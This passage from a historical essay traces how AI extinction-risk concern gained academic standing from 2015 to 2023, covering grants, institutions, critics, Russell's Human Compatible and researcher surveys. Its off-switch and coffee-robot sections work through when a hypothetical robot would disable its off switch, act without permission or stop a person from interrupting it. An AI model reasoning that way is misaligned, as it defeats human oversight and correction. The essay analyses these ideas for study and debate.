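The grant programme also involved people who would shape the technical field. Dario Amodei helped Open Philanthropy review the first round of applications, and Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt both won grants. A year later, all three co-wrote *Concrete Problems* with three others. Katja Grace reported in *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015) that her project, AI Impacts, had received $49,310, enough for a part-time researcher. Vardi also took a grant, though he criticised Bostrom's AAAI talk the following February. Vincent Conitzer, who described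 the talk's cool reception, received one too.

Deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the round's winners, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). Reviewers had advised finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out, perhaps because the grants were too small to be worth the effort. FLI had attracted several of AI's established leaders, but fewer of the people building neural networks. This weakness matters a good deal for 2023 because Hinton and Bengio belonged to the latter group.

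### How Open Philanthropy came in

Musk's gift covered at most $6 million of the round, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 so that FLI could fund every proposal the panel thought among the strongest. Open Philanthropy soon became the field's main donor. Its director, Holden Karnofsky, had rejected MIRI's case in 2012. He explained his change of mind in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Open Philanthropy, 2016), which is unusually good evidence of how the early academic work affected one influential person's opinion.

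In 2012 Karnofsky inferred from the experts' silence that they probably had a strong argument against MIRI. His best guess at that argument was his own objection, that an advanced AI might be a tool and not an agent. But silence counts against an idea only if the experts have thought about it. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked in machine learning and gathered that most of their colleagues had no concrete reason for dismissing the risk and were either uninterested or afraid of looking unserious.

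Karnofsky skimmed *Superintelligence* before it came out and thought it restated MIRI's arguments more clearly and carefully. He would have expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it drew a lot of praise, Russell agreed that alignment was a problem, and the critics' objections seemed weak to Karnofsky. Nobody in AI used his tool argument. He called the book's reception his "most dramatic update" on the subject.

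Open Philanthropy began a brief investigation of AI risk in January 2014, but paused it when it heard about the Puerto Rico conference and sent representatives there. Karnofsky concluded from the conference that the experts had no decisive counterargument, though he recognized that the open letter did not endorse Bostrom.

This case supports the view that the early work mattered, since a book and a conference removed a particular reason for doubt. But Karnofsky also credited technical progress. Reinforcement learning had made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools, and deep learning had made him think that people might not be able to see how a system reached its decisions. He was also a donor with time to investigate and had thought about the subject since 2007, whereas an AI researcher running a laboratory had less reason to go through the same steps.

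In 2016 Karnofsky made AI risk a major priority in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He thought there was at least a 10% chance of developing AI within twenty years that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. He wanted top AI researchers to take leading roles in work on the risks, but thought their field gave them little incentive.

That August, Open Philanthropy granted $5,555,550 over five years for a Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Russell. He already had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the US military's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. He did not plan to announce a centre without much more funding. His collaborators included Pieter Abbeel, who worked on robot learning, and Selman from the AAAI panel.

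Open Philanthropy was open about wanting to raise the subject's standing. Its *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) lists as one aim to "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI. It also forecasts a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation. Open Philanthropy renewed its support in January 2021 with a five-year grant of $11,955,246, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021). By 2023, Open Philanthropy had given $330 million to work on extreme AI risks, according to Campos and Schiff's history of the field's donors, *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*.

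### New institutions and the Asilomar principles

Universities, companies and the British government all set up new bodies in these years.

| Date | Institution | Purpose and backing |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | OpenAI, San Francisco | A nonprofit laboratory to build highly capable AI for everyone's benefit; Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and others pledged $1 billion |
| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | Technical research on alignment, mostly with Open Philanthropy's money |
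| October 2016 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | AI's short- and long-term effects, with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust |
| October 2017 | DeepMind Ethics & Society, London | The company's unit for AI's effects on society |
| November 2017 | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, London | Advice to the British government |

Huw Price, a co-founder of CSER, directed the Leverhulme Centre.

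OpenAI and DeepMind also hired people to work on safety. Christiano and Amodei attended the dinner where OpenAI's founders planned the laboratory, and each later led its safety team. DeepMind's team included Krakovna and Leike, who worked on *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Safety researchers now worked alongside the people building the most advanced systems. In 2016 a leading machine learning conference held its first workshop on AI safety, where safety researchers could present their work.

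FLI held a second conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, where AAAI's panel had met eight years earlier. The participants agreed on 23 principles for AI, and several thousand people signed them, including Bengio, LeCun and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Most concern topics such as privacy, shared prosperity and cooperation between researchers, but one calls for planning against catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact.

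In 2015, eminent researchers signed an FLI letter that mentioned neither risk nor extinction. Two years later, similarly eminent researchers signed a list of 23 principles that included the word "existential", nearly six years before ChatGPT. This suggests that the subject had become easier to mention in public. It does not show that the signatories were alarmed, because someone who thought the expected impact was close to zero could also sign, and few people refuse to sign a whole list because they disagree with one principle.

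Four months earlier, in September 2016, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study, which Horvitz had started, had published a more sceptical first report. Its 17 panel members, including Etzioni, found no reason to worry that AI was an imminent threat to humanity. They did not expect anyone to develop machines with lasting goals of their own in the near future.

Horvitz had listed the loss of control over AI among the study's subjects in 2014. But the panel's task was to describe life in a typical North American city in 2030, so it had little reason to consider what might happen later. Bostrom and Russell had not called the danger imminent either, so the panel's finding did not contradict them. The finding probably gives a fair picture of mainstream researchers' views at the time. They were more willing to discuss AI's effects on society than they had been in 2009, but still thought extinction was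 a subject for people outside their field.

### From mockery to politeness

During this period, David Krueger was a graduate student in Montreal, where Bengio led one of the most important groups in deep learning. In a 2026 memoir, Krueger recalls that other researchers had openly mocked concern about extinction, but by 2016 they mostly treated it with the same courtesy as any other research topic. He partly credits *Concrete Problems* and the first safety workshop for the change.

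When strangers at conferences asked Krueger about his work, he would tell them he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would say this was cool and describe their own research. If he asked whether they were worried, they usually said no and went back to talking about their work. He felt they were humouring him as they would a member of a cult.

Bengio moved further than most, according to Krueger. At first he seemed to regard the worry as nonsense, but he soon came to think it was valid and that a few people should work on it, though he thought other problems were more pressing. Russell had less influence in this circle than his reputation might suggest, because younger researchers associated him with the older, rule-based AI that machine learning had replaced.

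Krueger campaigns for action on AI risk and was writing from memory a decade later. He reconstructed Bengio's opinions in his own words, and Bengio's published remarks of January 2015 were already closer to the milder version. People may also have reacted more oddly to Krueger, who introduced his work as preventing the end of the world, than to colleagues who described theirs as research on robustness. Still, the general pattern is consistent with the spread of safety workshops at the main conferences by 2021.

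Krueger thinks the next big change was technological rather than cultural, because large language models finally showed AI researchers that the problems were real. His view carries some weight because he spent those years trying to persuade people by argument and might be expected to credit that effort. If he is right, the work of 2015 to 2019 made it acceptable to study AI risk but did little to change most researchers' beliefs about it.

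### Did money buy the standing?

Some critics think the subject became prominent because rich donors paid for it. The fullest account is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, then at or near Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. It describes an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. This community draws heavily on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort.

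In their account, four activities hold the community together: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They imagine an undergraduate who reads *Superintelligence* in a student group, decides to work on AI risk, joins a company that builds language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. Each activity reinforces the others, and members spread their ideas well beyond the group by taking jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations.

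Open Philanthropy disclosed personal and professional ties among people involved in the 2015 grants. Daniel Dewey, who helped to run the grant competition, was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision. A former director of MIRI, which was among the winners, was working at GiveWell, and MIRI's director at the time shared a house with two GiveWell analysts.

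These ties don't show that anyone funded bad research, and a belief can be true however people came to hold it. But they do affect how much weight the community's agreement deserves. If ten researchers learned an argument from the same book and draw their salaries from the same donor, their agreement is weaker evidence than that of ten people who reached it separately. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes a related complaint, that a small circle of friends and colleagues can mistake groupthink for truth. (The magazine gets most of its own money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.)

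Other critics worry more about what the money displaced. In their view, donors made a speculative danger respectable while AI systems were already discriminating against people, spying on them and putting them out of work. Burrell and Metcalf, scholars who edited a journal issue on the subject, wrote that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" seemed to limit what computer scientists could publish, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*.

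The ecologist Pueyo (2018) objected in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* that researchers had treated superintelligence as a technical problem when it was also a political one. Pueyo argued that even if engineers solved alignment and every firm had an AI that did exactly what the firm needed, competition would still favour the firms that grew fastest. If those firms could grow faster by cutting wages, using up resources or dispensing with people, their AIs would help them do so. Pueyo also repeated a suspicion that Musk's gift was meant to pre-empt public hostility to AI.

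The 2015 grants did address present and political problems, since they paid for work on weapons, employment and legal liability. It is also not obvious that the same money would otherwise have gone to research on discrimination, because a donor who cares mainly about extinction would probably have spent it on preventing some other global catastrophe.

The published research does not show much crowding out either. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed, that had appeared by November 2023. The number per year had grown since 2016, and the largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, which are problems for ordinary systems today. But the search covered any paper on making AI "robust", so it included much engineering research that had nothing to do with these donors. Better evidence against crowding out is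 that research on AI ethics grew quickly over the same years. In Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers, ethics papers outnumbered safety papers until 2025.

The timing also counts against the critics' account. If money had bought the field respect, that respect should have followed within a few years, but Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered the field "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compared their attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

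Donors' money may explain why there were so many safety researchers by 2023, but it is a poor explanation of why Bengio and Hinton changed their minds. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $2.4 million over four years for safety research in Montreal, most of it to Bengio and his co-investigators, yet Bengio did not start to warn of extinction until 2023. Hinton worked at Google and did not need such grants.

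Some critics within the field object instead that the money made AI more dangerous. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Campos and Schiff report that some people who fear AI believe the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up the whole industry. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds Open Philanthropy, and others replied that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some say over safety.

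Yudkowsky had earlier introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, MIRI's main donor, who became the company's first investor. Nobody can say how much such help sped up the arrival of capable language models, and a well-connected company could probably have found other backers. But people who worried about AI were among the early supporters of both laboratories, so they may have hastened the models of 2023 with money as well as research.

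### Where the people went

Much of the money paid for salaries and training, and some of the people it supported were in influential positions by 2023. Amodei had left OpenAI to start Anthropic, a rival company that builds the Claude models. Christiano had also left OpenAI, to found the Alignment Research Center, which set up a group to test companies' models for dangerous abilities. Steinhardt, like Russell, was a professor at Berkeley. Helen Toner, one of the GiveWell analysts in the shared house, sat on OpenAI's board with Ilya Sutskever.

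The most obvious link to Hinton was his former student Sutskever, who had attended the Puerto Rico conference and co-founded OpenAI. But Sutskever was known for making neural networks more capable and did not come from the safety field. His career shows that someone close to Hinton knew the arguments. It does not show that he passed them on, or that Hinton, who had made the point about control himself in 2015, needed to hear them.

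The connection to Bengio is stronger. Krueger had trained in Montreal and was an academic at Cambridge by 2023, and Bengio's institute had been receiving money for safety research since 2017. For most of a decade Bengio could hear the case for worrying from people he knew, but it did not convince him that the problem was urgent. When he did become alarmed, he already knew people who had spent years working on it.

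## 2019: Russell's Human Compatible and its critics

In October 2019 Stuart Russell published *Human Compatible*. He wrote it for general readers but hoped it would also convince AI specialists to "rethink their fundamental assumptions". Much like Bostrom, he warned that people might give a machine the wrong objective and then be unable to stop it. But Russell had a standing in the field that Bostrom lacked. According to his publisher, more than 1,300 universities in 118 countries used the AI textbook he had written with Peter Norvig. Many of the researchers who resented a philosopher's predictions about AI had probably learned the subject from his book.

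The reviewer in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) valued *Human Compatible* partly as "crystallized proof" that top scientists now thought AI safety worth a book. In slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published, Russell asked "Where did we go wrong?" and pointed to the first three editions of his own textbook, which had assumed that people give a machine its objective.

### The case against the standard model

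Russell describes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which engineers build an optimising machine, give it a fixed objective and leave it to find the best way of achieving it. Other fields work the same way. Control engineers minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise the expected error of a prediction, and economists design policies to maximise welfare.

The standard model works well for chess, where the rules define winning. Elsewhere, people can rarely write down everything they care about, and Russell had argued in 2014 that an optimiser may push whatever they leave out to an extreme. A more capable machine makes this worse, because it achieves the wrong objective more completely. Russell concluded that the danger was that AI researchers would "succeed too well".

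Russell's main present-day example was the software that chooses what people see on social media. Its usual objective was to maximise clicks, which it can do either by learning what each user likes or by changing the user. People with extreme political views click more predictably, so software that gradually makes a user more extreme will get more clicks, even though influencing politics is not part of its objective. Russell blamed such software for the resurgence of fascism, among other things. That claim goes well beyond his argument, which explains why the software might push people towards extremes but does not establish how much it has done so.

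Russell wrote that superintelligence would take several breakthroughs and was quite unlikely to come in the next few years. At a meeting of the World Economic Forum, he had guessed that it might arrive within his children's lifetime, and had stressed that this was off the record. Dihal (2020), in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, recounts that a newspaper article appeared less than two hours later.

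### Three principles and the assistance game

Russell wanted to replace the standard model with machines that follow three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are. It learns about them from human behaviour, including what people choose, request, forbid and leave alone.

The second principle, that the machine is uncertain about its objective, is the unusual one. In the 1980s AI researchers accepted that a machine must be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of its actions, but they still assumed that it knew its objective. Russell (2022) grants in *If We Succeed* that uncertainty about the objective sometimes makes no difference. A machine that can never learn more about what people want can average the possible objectives and treat the result as its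 fixed objective. The uncertainty matters when people can give the machine more information later.

An assistance game puts these principles into mathematical form. In the simplest version, a person and a robot both try to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them. The robot starts with a probability for each set of preferences the person might have and revises these probabilities as it observes what the person does. The person can also act deliberately to teach the robot.

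*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives an example of a robot learning a person's preferences. The robot has to find out how much butter someone likes in a risotto, but it sees only comparisons, such as a preference for 6.5 units over 3.5. After 30 comparisons, its best estimate ranks the possible amounts as the person would. It still cannot determine how strong the person's preferences are, because people with mild and strong preferences can make the same choices.

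The reward models that OpenAI and DeepMind developed in 2017 also learn from comparisons. But an agent trained with one collects as much predicted reward as it can, whereas the robot in an assistance game also takes into account that its prediction may be wrong.

### The off-switch game

In DeepMind's gridworlds, an agent that maximised a fixed reward had a reason to disable its own off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, worked out when a robot would not disable its off switch.

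The robot has three options when it considers an action. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 that the action is worth +10 to the person and 0.4 that it is worth −20, and that the person knows which is true.

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
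- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring to the person: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the person blocks the action only when it is bad. A robot that could only average its possible objectives would calculate −2 and switch itself off, losing the chance of a good outcome.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the person always chooses correctly, the robot's gain from deferring is the smaller of the expected benefit from cases in which the action is good (here 0.6 × 10 = 6) and the expected harm from cases in which it is bad (0.4 × 20 = 8). Neither can be negative, so deferring never leaves the robot worse off, and it leaves the robot strictly better off if the robot thinks both cases are possible. The same reasoning shows that free information cannot make a sensible person's decisions worse on average. The robot leaves the switch working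 because a person who presses it gives evidence that the action would do harm, so it doesn't need an instinct of obedience.

The gain from asking shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and it can disappear if the person makes mistakes. In the table, the values stay at +10 and −20 while the probability that the action is good varies. The last column shows how often the person can choose wrongly before the robot does better without asking.

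| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a person who never errs | Gain over the next best option | Highest error rate at which deferring pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

In the first row, a person who errs with probability *e* makes deferring worth 6 × (1 − *e*) − 8 × *e*, or 6 − 14*e*. This falls below 0 when *e* is more than about 43%, and the robot then switches itself off. In the other rows, a robot facing a person who errs too often goes ahead without permission. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but the trade-off is similar.)

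A robot should sometimes act without giving a person the chance to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagined a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car can be fairly sure what it is supposed to do, and it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

The same calculation is dangerous when the robot is certain and wrong. Suppose it is sure that an action is worth +10 when the true value is −20. Asking cannot improve the result it expects, so even a slight chance that the person will err makes acting look better to the robot. If the person reaches for the switch, the robot treats this as a mistake. The theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that the robot's initial probabilities are sound. A machine much more capable than people might also have good reason to think that they often err.

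Designers cannot solve this by making a robot extremely uncertain, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. They also admitted that the robot in their game can learn about a person's preferences only from that person's decision about the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed and then decide for itself.

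Benavoli and colleagues rebuilt the off-switch game so that the robot learns from people's choices and people sometimes choose badly. They confirmed that uncertainty about what people want is necessary, but not sufficient, for the robot to leave its off switch alone.

### Whose preferences, and which ones?

Some critics thought Russell's approach relied on an unrealistic picture of people. In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), one of whom worked at Russell's centre in Berkeley, complained that formal work in AI safety often assumed perfectly rational agents and inherited old controversies from economics about how to combine people's preferences.

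Russell had anticipated part of this. He agreed that people don't behave rationally and noted that a machine watching someone lose at chess might infer that the person wanted to lose. He assumed only that an adult shown two possible future lives in enough detail could usually say which was better. Avoiding a catastrophe requires even less, because people only have to recognise one when they see it described. If someone prefers plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain and pineapple to sausage, they will always prefer another pizza to the one a robot serves, but the robot can still infer that they would rather have any of the three than go hungry.

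Russell listed two other, more serious difficulties as open research questions. A machine that affects many people must weigh their preferences against each other, including those of people who want to hurt others. Preferences also change, and a machine might gradually mould them into ones that are easier to satisfy, which would repeat the social media problem in a system designed to avoid it. Russell was also pessimistic about enforcement, because somebody could always build a machine of the old kind.

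### Russell's answers to the sceptics

Russell complained that other AI researchers had mostly responded to the risk with "various forms of denial". The table lists some of the objections he answered, as he described them in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of the book.

| Objection | Russell's reply |
|---|---|
| People can simply switch the machine off | A superintelligent machine would foresee this and prevent it, because it could not achieve its objective while off |
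| Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing (Kevin Kelly, founding editor of *Wired*) | Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, but people still decide whether chimpanzees survive |
| It is too early to worry (Andrew Ng) | If an asteroid were due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to prepare |
| A culture of safety will deal with serious risks (the psychologist Steven Pinker) | Such a culture consists of people pointing out what could go wrong, and it did not prevent Chernobyl |
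| Warnings ignore the benefits (Oren Etzioni) | Nobody would build AI without the benefits, and an accident could destroy them |

Russell's asteroid analogy is a weaker reply to Ng than it looks, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, whereas Ng doubted that anyone knew enough about future AI to prepare for it. The off-switch game is a better answer. Although it is very simple, researchers used it to prove something about control without knowing how anyone would build a superintelligence.

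### The debate over the coffee robot

Yann LeCun of Facebook and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had meanwhile argued the opposite in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published by Scientific American on 26 September 2019. They wrote that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution. Orangutans are intelligent but mostly solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador argued that because AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, they have no survival instinct, and their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". The two were more worried about weapons and lost jobs.

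Bostrom would have agreed that intelligence can serve almost any goal, which is his orthogonality thesis. Neither his argument nor Russell's relied on a survival instinct. When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, a reader pointed out that a machine told to make money on the stock market would resist being shut down because it could not make money once it was off. Russell joined in, and a rare direct exchange followed between leading researchers on instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different goals would seek some of the same means. The forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange, and The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (10 October 2019) reported on it.

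Russell described a toy problem in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that "switches off" the person. The robot's best strategy is to press the button, however small the chance of being switched off, even though it has no built-in hatred, ambition or wish to live.

The result depends on how risky it is for the robot to press the button. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of interruption is 1%. The robot expects 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. But if pressing the button brings a 5% risk of failure, perhaps because other people fight back, the robot expects only 0.95 and does better to leave the person alone. Zador made this objection, writing that killing people is dangerous for a robot that is not all-powerful, and that an all-powerful one could put a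 force field around its off switch instead. Russell replied that he was trying to avoid, among other things, a robot that nobody could ever switch off.

LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a "fantasy world" where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them foolish objectives without safeguards. He compared omitting the safeguards to building cars without brakes. He added that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that designers could add new terms to its objective if it misbehaved. If all else failed, he said, a second machine with similar computing power, built only to stop the first, would win.

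The point about delivering the coffee holds for a task that ends, but not for an open-ended one such as making money. The second machine would also need a good objective, and Russell found the idea of armed guardian robots "frankly terrifying".

Francesca Rossi, another signatory of the 2015 open letter, asked why anyone would build machines that did not share human values. She accepted that alignment was still a research challenge but was more optimistic than Russell about solving it. Russell answered that people were building such machines "all the time" and gave software that maximised clicks as an example. LeCun responded that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a measure. He saw this as the way society normally corrects mistakes. Russell thought it proved his own case, because a company full of experts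 had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people.

Russell and LeCun were both right about Facebook, which chose a bad objective and then changed it. They disagreed about whether people could still make such a change if the system were much more capable. LeCun thought machines would be easier to correct than people or corporations, because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly. He wrote that anything that threatened humanity's existence would have to be "explicitly designed as such". Russell gave climate change as a counterexample, since nobody designed it, and argued that fossil-fuel companies had outmanoeuvred everyone who tried to stop them. In his view, a capable machine with a fixed objective would try to prevent the modification LeCun was counting on.

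LeCun also said that existing AI systems were not autonomous. Engineers trained them in advance, and the systems then did their tasks without pursuing an objective in the real world. This was a fair description of most AI in 2019. Until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, he wrote, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". His confidence therefore depended on the technology of the time.

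### Bengio's position in 2019

Yoshua Bengio mediated, summarising each side fairly and concluding that the dispute came down to whether people could handle misaligned values. He feared it was "not clear we can for sure", but thought it reasonable to expect that they would in future. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was unwilling to accept even a 0.1% existential risk.

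His greatest concern was human misuse. Even if researchers knew how to build safe AI, someone greedy for power could release a dangerous system, which would not have to be superintelligent. He also found it hard to deny completely that AI systems might one day foil people's attempts to give them harmless objectives. He liked Russell's use of uncertainty and wanted more research. In his last comment, he warned that as machines and organisations became more powerful, mistakes in their objectives could threaten all of society and leave little time to react.

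In 2015 Bengio had suspected that a wall of complexity might keep machines from becoming superintelligent. By October 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, he accepted much of the argument for AI risk and could explain it using concepts that Bostrom and Russell had made familiar. But he assured another participant that superintelligent machines were "not for tomorrow". He and LeCun agreed that the risk under discussion was quite different from the Terminator scenarios in the media. Bengio did not treat the danger as urgent, which suggests that argument alone had only partly changed his mind.

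### Melanie Mitchell's criticism

A few weeks later, Mitchell (2019) attacked *Human Compatible* in a *New York Times* article, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*. She took up one of Russell's examples, a superintelligent climate control system that decides to restore carbon dioxide to its old level by reducing the human population to zero. Mitchell did not believe a machine could be clever enough to defeat humanity but lack the common sense to see that nobody wanted that.

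Mitchell argued that human intelligence is tightly integrated. Emotions, social judgment and even "irrational" biases may be part of what makes people generally intelligent, so engineers could not remove them and keep the rest. She quoted the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". A person's neurons do elaborate calculations, but the person cannot use them to add up a grocery bill, and a truly intelligent machine might be similarly limited. She thought such a machine would also acquire its goals, and the values to keep them in check, gradually by living in human society. Mitchell admitted that she could not prove this, and she expected such machines to take "many decades, if not centuries".

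Mitchell and LeCun reached the same conclusion from opposite premises, so a sceptic cannot consistently use both arguments. LeCun thought intelligence and goals are separate, so people could safely choose a machine's goals, while Mitchell thought the two are connected and a machine would therefore develop decent goals.

Russell had already replied to a similar objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought a program clever enough to subvert society would have to understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell agreed that it might understand this, but said the problems would be "none of its concern" if its objective did not include them. He compared such a program to a self-driving car, which does not start refusing addresses divisible by 17 as its driving improves.

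The car example answers Brooks but only part of Mitchell's case, because driving is a narrow skill and her claim was about general intelligence. She thought a machine could be generally intelligent only if it had absorbed human values. Russell showed that the standard theory of rational agents does not require this, but Mitchell doubted that the theory described any real mind, and neither of them had a generally intelligent machine to examine.

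These exchanges took place in newspapers and magazines and on Facebook. As late as 2025, Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any scholarly work that set out the sceptics' case rigorously. A researcher weighing both sides in 2019 had a book and several technical papers from one side, and opinion pieces and a comment thread from the other. The lack of scholarly work may have left the sceptics' best arguments undeveloped, but it doesn't show that the sceptics were wrong.

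### Who was persuaded

Russell's publisher, Penguin, quotes praise for the book from two Turing Award winners. Judea Pearl, who did much to bring probability into AI, wrote that it "made me a convert" to Russell's concerns about controlling superintelligent machines. Bengio called it "essential reading if you care about our future" and said it addressed the fundamental challenge of machines that do what people ask but not what they intend.

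Such comments tend to be generous because publishers collect them to sell books. Bengio's comment shows that he thought the problem important, which fits his remarks on Facebook, but he did not mention extinction or say that the book had changed his mind. He later gave his own account of its effect on him. Pearl's comment is better evidence, because he said three years before ChatGPT that this particular book had converted him. He also contrasted Russell, as a leading authority on AI, with "outside alarmists and futurists", so Russell's standing probably mattered to him as well as the argument.

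Russell's reputation mattered less to the people who trained neural networks. David Krueger recalled that younger researchers associated him with an older school of AI. Pearl had worked on the kind of probabilistic reasoning Russell favoured, so his conversion is weak evidence of what neural network researchers thought.

Russell's forecasts gave deep learning researchers some reason to doubt him. In spring 2022 he wrote that language models' grasp of language was "brittle and often parrot-like" and that it seemed too optimistic to expect general AI from more data and computing power. He thought the field would probably return during the next decade to systems built on logic and probability, with deep learning in a supporting role. ChatGPT came out later that year. Russell's argument about objectives did not depend on this forecast, but researchers who thought he had misjudged the technology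 might well have discounted his warnings too.

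## 2016 to 2023: surveys of machine learning researchers

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at the main machine learning conferences. They wanted to know what ordinary researchers in the field thought, whereas the 2019 debate about the coffee robot involved only a few people, most of them famous. A team that shared two members with Grace's ran a similar survey in 2019. Respondents answered in confidence, so they could admit to worries that might have embarrassed them among colleagues.

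The surveys were a product of the early academic work. FLI, Open Philanthropy and Bostrom's institute supported the 2016 survey, and in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues thanked Bostrom for inspiring it. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports on the 2019 survey. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the results for 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in a journal in 2025) compares the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

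A dash in the table means that there is no comparable figure.

| | May–June 2016 | September–October 2019 | June–August 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People invited | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2015 | Authors at the same conferences in 2018, and people who had answered in 2016 | A random half of the authors at the same conferences in 2021 | Authors at six conferences and journals in 2022 |
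| Replies | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | 524 of 3,030 (17%) | 738 of about 4,271 (17%) | 2,778 of 18,459 (15%) |
| Want more priority for AI safety research | 47% or 49% | 68% (different definition) | 69% | 70% |
| Call Russell's problem "very important" or "among the most important" | 39% | – | 58% | 54% |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome, mean | 9% | – | 14% | 9% |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 2% (slightly different question) | 5% | 5% |
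| Even odds of high-level machine intelligence by | 2061 | – | 2060 | 2047 |

The two figures for 2016 come from the original paper's table and AI Impacts' later analysis, and the difference is too small to matter. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is used here in the stricter sense of machines that outperform human workers at every task. The example of an extremely bad outcome was human extinction.

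### Support for safety research rose before ChatGPT

Grace and her colleagues defined AI safety research as research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable. Their examples were making systems easier to interpret, studying long-term existential risks, proving mathematically that systems behave as specified, and policy research. They asked respondents whether society should give such work more priority than it did at the time.

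About half of respondents chose "more" or "much more" in 2016, and more than two thirds did in 2022. The share hardly moved after ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. The samples were fairly small because each person saw only a random selection of the questions. Grace and colleagues had 167 answers to this question for 2016 and 263 for 2022. With samples of this size, the 19-point rise has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Sampling error is therefore very unlikely to explain the rise before ChatGPT, but it could easily explain the change of a point or two afterwards. Opinion also became stronger between 2016 and 2022. The share choosing "much more" went from 14% to 33%, while the share choosing "more" was 35% in both years.

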